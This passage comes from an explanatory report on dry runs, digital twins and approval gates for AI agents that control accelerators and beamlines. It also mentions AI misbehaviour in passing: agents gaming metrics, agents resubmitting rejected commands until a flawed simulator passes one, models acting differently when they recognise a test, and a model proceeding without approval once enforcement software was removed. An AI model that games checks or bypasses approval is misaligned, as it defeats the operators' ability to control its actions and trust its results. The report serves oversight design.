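Researchers call the difference between simulated and real behaviour the "reality gap". Liu and David attribute it to simulators that ignore seemingly minor factors, such as friction, lighting changes and sensor delays.

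At ARES, one such factor is hysteresis. A magnet's iron core keeps some of its magnetisation when the current changes, so returning to an earlier current does not restore exactly the same field. After Bayesian optimisation finished exploring, it returned the magnets to the best settings it had found. The beam error then differed from the value first measured at those settings by a median of 11 micrometres and a maximum of 42. In a simulation without hysteresis or drift, the beam would return exactly. An agent's plan to try a change and then restore the old settings could therefore pass a simulated dry run but leave the real beam slightly different.

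Noise can make a method that performs better in simulation fail on hardware. Kaiser and colleagues tried versions of Bayesian optimisation that concentrated on the most promising settings instead of exploring. These versions were faster and more accurate in simulation but failed on the accelerator. If noise makes one reading look too good, such a method can get stuck near that setting.

Delays can turn a correct calculation into an unstable one. Suppose the beam is 1 mm off-centre and a script shifts it back by the full amount of each reading. With current readings, one correction is enough. If each reading is one step old, the script keeps correcting errors it has already fixed, and the beam's offset runs through

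1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1 mm

and then repeats. A simulator that updates instantly would pass this script.

Faults also make hardware differ from a simulator, which normally contains only working equipment. Kaiser and colleagues simulated a quadrupole whose power supply had failed before tuning began. The network had never been trained with a broken magnet, but it still achieved an average error of 40 micrometres, compared with 16 normally. However, the simulated magnet's reading correctly showed the failure, so the result does not cover a device that stops working while its PV continues to show the requested value.

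### Optimisers that exploit errors

A simulator that is accurate for most settings can still mislead a program that searches for the best one, because the search tends to pick settings whose results the simulator overestimates. For example, a program maximizing energy could choose a phase at which the previous section's straight-line fit predicts an impossible 106% of the maximum.

Kaiser and colleagues documented a similar failure at ARES, but it was caused by a faulty measurement rather than faulty physics in the simulator. When the beam missed the part of the screen visible to the camera, the software still calculated a position and size from the image. Some of these meaningless values were close to the target. Bayesian optimisation learned from them and converged on magnet settings that kept the beam out of view.

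The team responded by adding 10 points to the score when the beam was in the camera's view and subtracting 10 when it was not. This removed the false reward but did not show where the beam had gone, so the optimiser could take many arbitrary steps before finding it again. The trained network usually recovered the beam within a few steps.

Language-model agents can exploit a faulty score too. Reed and colleagues list "metric gaming" among these agents' common failure modes and recommend locking the important measures in advance so the agent can't alter them. This protects the scoring code but does not correct errors in the simulator that supplies the results.

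Dry runs are vulnerable to the same problem if an agent can revise a rejected command and try again. Suppose the simulator wrongly accepts 5% of harmful commands. If an agent submits 20 harmful variations, and the simulator's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

An agent that stops at the first version the simulation accepts can end up with one that passed only because of a simulation error, even if the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone. Rechecking that version on a differently built simulation would help, as long as the second simulation doesn't share the error. The record should also include the rejected attempts, because a pass on the twentieth try is weaker evidence than a pass on the first.

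Another remedy is to steer the optimiser away from settings where its predictions may be unreliable. In early tests on the Fermilab Booster, ordinary Bayesian optimisation several times reduced the beam's efficiency far below the permitted level. Kuklev and colleagues then penalised settings that were uncertain, noisy or far from previous measurements. With these penalties in place, they adjusted 24 quadrupole settings while raising the beam to its normal operating intensity, without any beam aborts.

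### Randomising the simulator

Liu and David describe domain randomisation as the most common remedy for the reality gap. Developers vary the simulator's uncertain parameters during training, so that a controller can't succeed by adapting to one version of the machine. For example, they varied the misalignments in training for ARES and the instability in training for LIGO.

Testing a command on several plausible versions of the machine applies the same idea to a dry run. If the command is harmful in 10% of the plausible versions, a single test has a 10% chance of revealing this, while 25 independently chosen versions have a chance of

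1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 93%.

Varying a simulation's parameters covers only the uncertainties that developers include. Varying the frequency of LIGO's instability did not add the missing suspension stages to the model. At ARES, choosing suitable variations took specialised engineering and much fine-tuning, and the network's performance still fell on the real machine. Very wide parameter ranges also cause more false alarms.

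Developers can also limit how much a controller learns about its simulator. The LIGO network used in December 2024 receives only the latest 256 sets of values, which cover one second, and has no other memory. Buchli and colleagues chose a network without long-term memory partly so that it could not memorise slow effects peculiar to the simulation.

Training on the real machine avoids the gap between simulation and hardware. *First Experimental Demonstration of Machine Learning-Based Tuning* (Haj Tahar, 2026) describes a reinforcement-learning agent that trained on Injector 2, a cyclotron at Switzerland's Paul Scherrer Institute. The agent adjusted several magnets and radio-frequency devices during a 12-day campaign. This approach needs a lot of machine time, and every mistake during training happens on real equipment.

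### The failure rate behind a clean record

A facility may eventually have a long record of agent actions that passed a dry run and then worked on the hardware. Even a perfect record leaves room for some failures. If each action independently has a probability p of failing, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

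(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

After 300 clean runs, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, an agent that carries out 50 actions a day would fail once every two days on average. A single clean run is almost no evidence of reliability, because the exact formula gives an upper bound of 95% on the failure rate.

Existing automation sets a demanding standard for agents. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Do Robots Dream of Electron Beams?* reports that automated beamlines for studying protein crystals and similar samples routinely reach 99.96% reliability. An agent would need about 7,500 runs without a failure to support a claim that it fails at most 0.04% of the time. One of these beamlines mounted almost 13,000 samples in four months. At that rate, 7,500 runs would take a little over two months, but an agent that handles a few unusual requests a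 day would need years.

A single failure in 300 runs raises the upper bound to about 1.6%, and the facility would need roughly 474 runs in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1%.

The runs also have to be independent. If an agent repeats the same ten requests 30 times each, and the result depends almost entirely on the request, the 300 runs amount to closer to ten independent tests. The upper bound for new requests of that kind is then about 26%.

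Three hundred simulator runs without a failure put an upper bound on the likely failure rate in that simulator, but they don't show how many accepted commands would fail on the real machine. At ARES, 300 simulated runs gave a quite precise estimate of the network's success rate in simulation, but its success rate on the accelerator was less than half as high.

Even a clean record on hardware applies only to similar requests and conditions. Suppose 300 varied sample moves succeed, but 5% of the agent's future work will involve magnets it has never controlled. The record gives no upper limit on failures for that 5%. In the worst case, the overall failure rate could be

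0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 6%.

The facility would need separate evidence for the magnet changes, however many more sample moves succeeded.

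## From a passed dry run to a live command

A passed dry run shows that an action worked in a simulation from one starting state. The real machine may behave differently, and it may have changed since the test. So staff need a release procedure that specifies what they are approving, what a program must recheck just before the action runs, and what to do if the result is wrong.

### From proposal to recovery

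Suppose an agent plans to move an X-ray detector closer to a sample. The detector is 300 mm from the sample, and a small sample holder extends 50 mm towards the detector.

| Step | What happens in the example |
|---|---|
| Proposal | The agent submits code to bring the detector to 200 mm. |
| Dry run | The staging environment copies the beamline's current state, runs the code and records the changes. |
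| Rejection or pass | If the simulated gap between detector and holder falls below 20 mm, the agent receives the reason. Otherwise, the action goes to a reviewer. |
| Approval | A scientist compares the recorded changes with the request and approves the move under stated conditions. |
| Fresh check | Just before the move, a program compares the live beamline with those conditions. |
| Execution | The motor moves within its speed and travel limits while a lock keeps other programs from using it. |
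| Measurement | A program compares the detector's final position with the intended 200 mm. |
| Recovery | If the move fails, the sequence stops, and staff or a tested routine return the beamline to a known state. |

A rejection should include the rule and the values that broke it, so the agent can correct its plan. The facility should limit the number of attempts, because each revised plan is another chance to pass only because of an error in the simulator.

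Software outside the AI model needs to enforce the approval step. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes an assistant built this way, which works with a digital twin of the Greek electricity transmission network. When the model proposes a restricted action, the software issues a single-use token that is valid for one user, one session, one tool and one exact set of arguments. By default, the token expires after 300 seconds. The operator confirms the action in a separate prompt, so a remark in the chat cannot count as consent.

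In 1,416 test runs with four language models, no restricted action went ahead without approval. When Mylonas and colleagues removed the enforcement software, their main model went ahead without approval in all 45 runs where approval was required. The checks added only 12 to 16 milliseconds per request. But the restricted actions were simulations and forecasts, not switching operations on the live grid. The token also fixes the action but not the state of the grid, which matters more when the action moves real equipment.

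### When the machine changes after the test

Suppose the scientist approves the detector move 20 minutes after the dry run. If somebody changes a relevant setting every 30 minutes on average, as in the earlier calculation, the chance of a change during the wait is about 49%. With a five-minute expiry, the chance is still about 15%.

In this case, the agent's code moves the detector by −100 mm from its current position, and a colleague has moved the detector to 140 mm during the wait. The code would now send the detector towards 40 mm, and the detector would hit the holder at 50 mm. A software limit at 30 mm would not prevent the collision.

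Approving the final position instead of the relative move prevents this collision, because the detector would stop at 200 mm wherever it started. But the colleague might instead leave the detector at 300 mm and replace the small holder with a furnace that extends 220 mm towards it. The same command to move to 200 mm, which was safe in the dry run, would then cause a collision.

The approval therefore has to include the conditions that made the test valid. Du and colleagues similarly recommend tying an approval to a specific target, a proposed change and the conditions under which it is valid, then checking these again before execution. Here, the target is this beamline's detector motor, the change is from 300 to 200 mm, and the conditions are that the small holder is in place and the gap stays above 20 mm.

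| Change after the dry run | Approved: relative move | Approved: final position | Approved: target, change and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reaches 200 mm | Reaches 200 mm | Reaches 200 mm |
| Detector now at 140 mm | Hits the holder | Moves back to 200 mm | Stops because the starting position differs |
| Furnace fitted | Hits the furnace | Hits the furnace | Stops because the holder differs |
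| Room 1 °C warmer | Reaches 200 mm | Reaches 200 mm | Reaches 200 mm |

Stopping when the detector is at 140 mm is cautious, since a move to 200 mm would have been safe. But the new position suggests somebody else is using the detector, and repeating the dry run for a single move takes little time.

### Which changes should cancel an approval

Computer scientists call this kind of problem "time of check to time of use". *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies the term to AI agents, which often read a state in one step and assume in a later step that it hasn't changed. The simplest defence is to cancel the approval after any change, but at a facility with hundreds of thousands of PVs, something is always changing, so hardly any command would run.

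In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured this drawback with 16 kinds of computer-administration task in a database. One task was to release a dataset that had passed validation. While the action was pending, another program made a change that was either harmful, such as marking the validation as failed, or harmless, such as updating an audit entry.

| Check at the moment of the write | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Actions completed safely, out of all test cases |
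|---|---|---|
| Has anything changed? | 100% | 29.0% |
| Has this record's version number changed? | 80% | 38.1% |
| Do the stated safety conditions still hold? | 0% | 74.4% |

None of these checks allowed an unsafe write in the main tests. Zheng and colleagues then tried five hazards that the stated conditions did not cover, and the third check let all five through. A furnace that nobody had recorded in a PV would be one such hazard. For an unusual set-up, someone may have to look at the beamline before approving the move.

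The timing of the check also matters. One program in the tests read the state, checked it and then wrote the new value in a separate step. When the harmful change came between the check and the write, this program made unsafe writes in 45.5% of all cases, the same rate as a program with no check.

A database can check a condition and write a value in one operation. An ordinary EPICS write carries a new value but no condition, so a facility would need a server program that does both steps while a lock keeps other clients out. Hardware also responds more slowly than a database. At 5 mm per second, the detector needs 20 seconds to travel 100 mm, so the lock has to last for the whole move, and the program should keep checking the conditions until the move ends.

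The test software, not the agent, should record the starting state. In one variant of the database test, the agent had to copy the record's version number into its proposal. Phi-4-mini, a small open-weight model, wrote a different number in 43.7% of its proposals. When the version check used the model's numbers, it allowed unsafe writes in 14.7% of cases. It allowed none when it used the version number recorded by the software.

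### Approving commands, code or an agent

A fixed list of commands is the easiest to approve. Each entry contains a PV and a value, and the release software can send exactly the list that passed the dry run. Taking the values from the execution trace also turns relative moves into absolute positions. But a fixed list cannot adjust to how the machine behaves. If a measurement is scheduled for the tenth minute of heating and the real sample warms more slowly than the simulated one, the measurement happens at the wrong temperature.

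Code that passed a dry run may take a different path on the real machine, even if it waits for the right temperature and the software verifies that nobody has edited the code since the test. For example, if a script repeats an alignment whenever the signal is weak, and the simulated signal was always strong, the dry run never tested the repeat. Developers can test it by running the simulation again with a weak signal.

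If an agent makes its decisions again on the live machine, it may write different code from the code it wrote in the dry run. Zheng and colleagues gave models the same scenarios with the same random seeds on different hardware. Llama-3.2-3B chose the same action every time but wrote the same version number in only 57% of cases. On a real machine, the agent also receives different images and readings from those in the dry run. If each of ten decisions has a 95% chance of matching the dry run, and the decisions are independent, the whole sequence has only about a 60% chance of matching.

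Some experiments do need decisions on the live machine. In the nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) work mentioned earlier, Reed and colleagues let an agent run 151 experiments unattended over 20.8 hours. The measured frequency drifted by tens of hertz during the run, so settings fixed at the start could have become unsuitable. *PACE-SIMS* (2026) describes an agent for secondary-ion mass spectrometry, which analyses a sample by removing material from its surface. A failed measurement may be impossible to repeat because the material is gone, so it helps if the agent can respond to unforeseen problems.

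Both agents worked within limits. Reed and colleagues agreed on an allowed range for every instrument setting beforehand, and a fixed program rejected any proposed experiment with a missing or out-of-range value. In *PACE-SIMS*, the agent requests changes, but they can happen only when a state machine (a program with a fixed set of states and permitted transitions between them) allows them.

In such experiments, people in effect approve a range of actions. This works well if every action in the range is acceptable. Otherwise, each new decision should go through the dry run as a new proposal, much as VERID checks each command block.

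Another option is to approve the agent itself. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes a "simulation gate" for business software. An agent that passes at least 95% of its simulated tests can go into service, one that passes 80–95% needs a human decision, and one that passes less than 80% cannot go into service.

A 95% pass rate would be too low for unsupervised work on an accelerator. If the 5% of failures carried over to the machine, an agent performing 50 actions a day would fail two or three times a day. The average can also hide which actions fail. AI models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may behave differently when they do. A facility can reasonably use pass rates to decide which tools an agent may try to use, but it should still approve consequential actions individually.

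### Executing in steps and measuring the result

For a large change, the release software can proceed in steps and compare each measurement with the dry run's prediction. In the earlier quadrupole example, the twin assumed that the magnet was centred, but the real magnet was 1 mm too low. The twin therefore passed a command that broke the loss limit of 1 electron in 1,000. The same calculation at intermediate strengths gives these losses:

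| Magnet strength | Loss predicted by the twin | Loss on the real machine |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 per m² | 1 in a million | 1 in 23,000 |
| 3 per m² | 1 in 130,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 3.5 per m² | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 650 |
| 4 per m² | 1 in 7,000 | 1 in 200 |

At a strength of 3, the real loss is still within the limit but is more than 40 times the predicted loss. If the loss monitors are sensitive enough to measure this loss, the software can stop there. A program that compared the loss only with the limit would continue to 3.5, where the loss exceeds the limit.

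The software may also send the relative detector move and get no reply. The motor may have completed the move anyway, so sending the command again could leave the detector at 100 mm instead of 200 mm. Du and colleagues advise finding out what happened to the first request before resubmitting it. They also warn against reporting an operation as cancelled until the equipment confirms the cancellation.

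Moving the detector back to 300 mm is a sensible recovery if the path is clear. Other changes are harder to reverse. Restoring a magnet's old current may not restore its old field exactly, and a sample that the measurement has used up can't be recovered. The facility should therefore test the recovery routine before the live run, starting from each state in which the script might stop. After a real recovery, the facility must take a new measurement to confirm that the beamline works, because the routine can finish without fixing the problem.

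### Plans and approvals in Osprey

Osprey produces a complete plan before it calls any tools. An operator can approve, edit or reject individual steps, according to Hellert and colleagues' paper on the platform. If a facility tested the plan in simulation before this review, any edited step would need a new test.

Osprey can save a session while it waits for approval and later resume it in the same state. This restores the agent's records but not the accelerator's settings. The paper does not describe a comparison with the live machine when the session resumes, so a plan based on the morning's readings could run after being approved in the afternoon.

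Osprey applies several checks before a write. According to Osprey's *Architecture Overview*, one compares the new value with the channel's minimum, maximum and largest permitted step. This check covers the tool for writing to a single channel, but not the tool that runs generated code. Osprey checks generated code for hardware writes using static analysis, which examines a program without running it. Static analysis can't always determine the value of a write, for example if the program calculates it from a measurement taken during the run, so the limits also have to apply while the code runs.

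The facility can set human approval for each tool to "always", "selective" or "skip". The selective setting lets Claude, the AI model, decide whether to ask. This setting is a poor choice for live writes because a model that has misunderstood a command may also misjudge its risk. The documentation's example of a write is a request to raise a steering magnet's current by 0.5 amperes. An operator asked to approve it should see the present and final currents as well as the increase.

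The Osprey paper describes no simulated dry run before a live write. Osprey's mock control system helps developers test an agent before they connect it to a machine, but it doesn't test each command. *Super Intelligence for Particle Accelerators Gets Another Boost*, an announcement from Berkeley Lab's accelerator division (ATAP), lists connecting Osprey to digital twins as work for the project's next phase.

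### The experiment at the Advanced Light Source

In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments*, Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues (2026) used Osprey for an experiment involving insertion devices, such as undulators, on the Advanced Light Source's storage ring. Operators adjust the X-rays by changing the gap between a device's rows of magnets, which also affects the electron beam.

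The user asked the agent to find the smallest and largest gap of each device over the previous three days, and then to write a script that would move each device from its largest gap to its smallest and back while measuring the beam's vertical size. At each of 30 points in each direction, the script had to wait five seconds and take five measurements at five per second. The aim was to check whether the beam size depended on the direction of travel, a form of hysteresis.

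The agent identified the PVs, retrieved the archived gaps and wrote three programs to calculate the ranges, run the scan and plot the results. It found no significant hysteresis.

Hellert and colleagues report that preparation took a few minutes instead of several hours, which they describe as a hundredfold reduction. The measurement took about an hour either way. If preparation took five hours by hand and three minutes with the agent, the total time would fall from six hours to just over one, a factor of nearly six. The comparison covers one task, and the manual time is an estimate of how long such a task typically takes.

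The agent's code ran in containers with separate modes for reading and writing, and an operator had to approve all write access to the control system. The request also limited each gap to its recent range. But one device may have been at its smallest gap only while another was wide open, so the scan could still have produced new combinations of gaps.

The paper reports no simulated dry run. A control-logic simulation could have checked the order of the movements and the waiting times, and a physics model could have estimated the effect of each combination of gaps. A mistake that lost the beam would have stopped work at more than 40 beamlines for at least 30 minutes.

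### Recommendations from the Advanced Photon Source

Du and colleagues (2026) mainly recommend restricting what an agent can reach. They suggest a dedicated EPICS gateway between the agent's computer and the control system. By default, the gateway would let the agent read selected PVs and write to none. Staff would then allow writes only to those a particular task needs. The agent could not remove this restriction by changing its own code.

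They also recommend a single lock shared by everyone who can change an instrument, including people at control screens. Only the lock's holder could operate the instrument, and the lock would expire safely if the holder's program failed.

The tool server BAIT MCP shows why the lock needs to cover all routes to the hardware. It sends an agent's writes through the Bluesky Queue Server, which rejects them while a measurement procedure is running. But the Queue Server cannot block a person or program that writes to EPICS directly. BAIT MCP also has no approval step, so the agent software connected to it has to provide one.

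For repeated tasks, Du and colleagues prefer tested routines to newly generated commands. The agent supplies only the values for these routines, within set limits. In one application at the Advanced Photon Source, an agent uses Osprey to measure emittance, which combines the beam's size and spread of angles. The agent chooses the configuration and starts an existing magnet scan, but it does not write the scan's code.

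Staff currently limit the accelerator agents' writes to well-defined measurement procedures like this one. Osprey does not yet prevent two agents from competing for the same part of the accelerator. Du and colleagues consider this acceptable only while write access remains this limited.

The routines have passed earlier tests, but their recommendations do not include a dry run that simulates the particular command from the machine's present state before a live write.

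### Whether limits and approval are enough

These examples support the view that hard limits and human approval make a twin unnecessary. The experiment at the Advanced Light Source and the unattended NMR experiments all succeeded without a reported dry run. A fixed limit is also easier to test than a twin and doesn't need refitting as the machine drifts.

The main objection is that limits on single values miss harmful sequences. For example, three steering magnets spaced 2 metres apart can guide the beam around an obstacle by deflecting it by 1, −2 and 1 milliradians in turn. The beam is 2 mm to the side at the second magnet and back on its original path after the third.

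Now suppose that a script sets the first magnet and pauses before setting the others. After 5 metres without other magnets, the beam is

0.001 × 5 m = 5 mm

off-centre, enough to hit the wall of a pipe with a 5 mm radius. Each setting can be well within its own limit, and the final combination is safe. A limit on step size would not help if the script completed all the small steps for the first magnet before starting on the second.

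A reviewer might miss the problem too, because the script contains three ordinary values. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, warns in its guidance on AI agents that sending every action to human review tires reviewers and leads them to approve actions without real scrutiny. It also warns against showing reviewers a proposed action without its possible consequences. A dry run can show them those consequences, in this case by plotting the beam's path after each write, so simulation is useful even when a person must approve the commands.

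There are other remedies besides a twin. Du and colleagues say control software should enforce limits that include forbidden combinations of instrument states, and a tested routine could change all three magnets together. If an agent can only choose among such routines, a dry run of every command may add little. Dry runs are more valuable when the agent writes new sequences, because nobody has tested those or written rules for all their intermediate states. This argument is based on reasoning about how such failures would happen. No published comparison appears to show how many incidents dry runs prevent at a working facility.

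### Protections when the twin is wrong

Some unsafe commands will pass the dry run and reach the hardware, so the protections there must not depend on the twin. Interlocks should respond to real sensors, and limits should come from the equipment's ratings or from measurements. If staff raised a magnet's current limit because the twin predicted that higher currents were safe, one error in the twin would defeat both the dry run and the limit.

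A command that passes the test should still go through the gateway and the lock, and the operator should still be able to stop the agent. The release software also has to refuse the command if the twin crashes or a required PV is unavailable, since a missing reading is not evidence that a condition holds. Comparing measurements between steps is useful for slow changes, but a beam can cause damage faster than this software can react, so the machine-protection system has to stop the beam in time.

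Interlocks and limits do little to protect the experiment itself, for example from an agent that overexposes a fragile sample. A scientist can reduce the loss by having the agent take one of 1,000 planned exposures and checking the image before allowing the rest. If a sample can survive only one exposure, the first trial should be on a spare.
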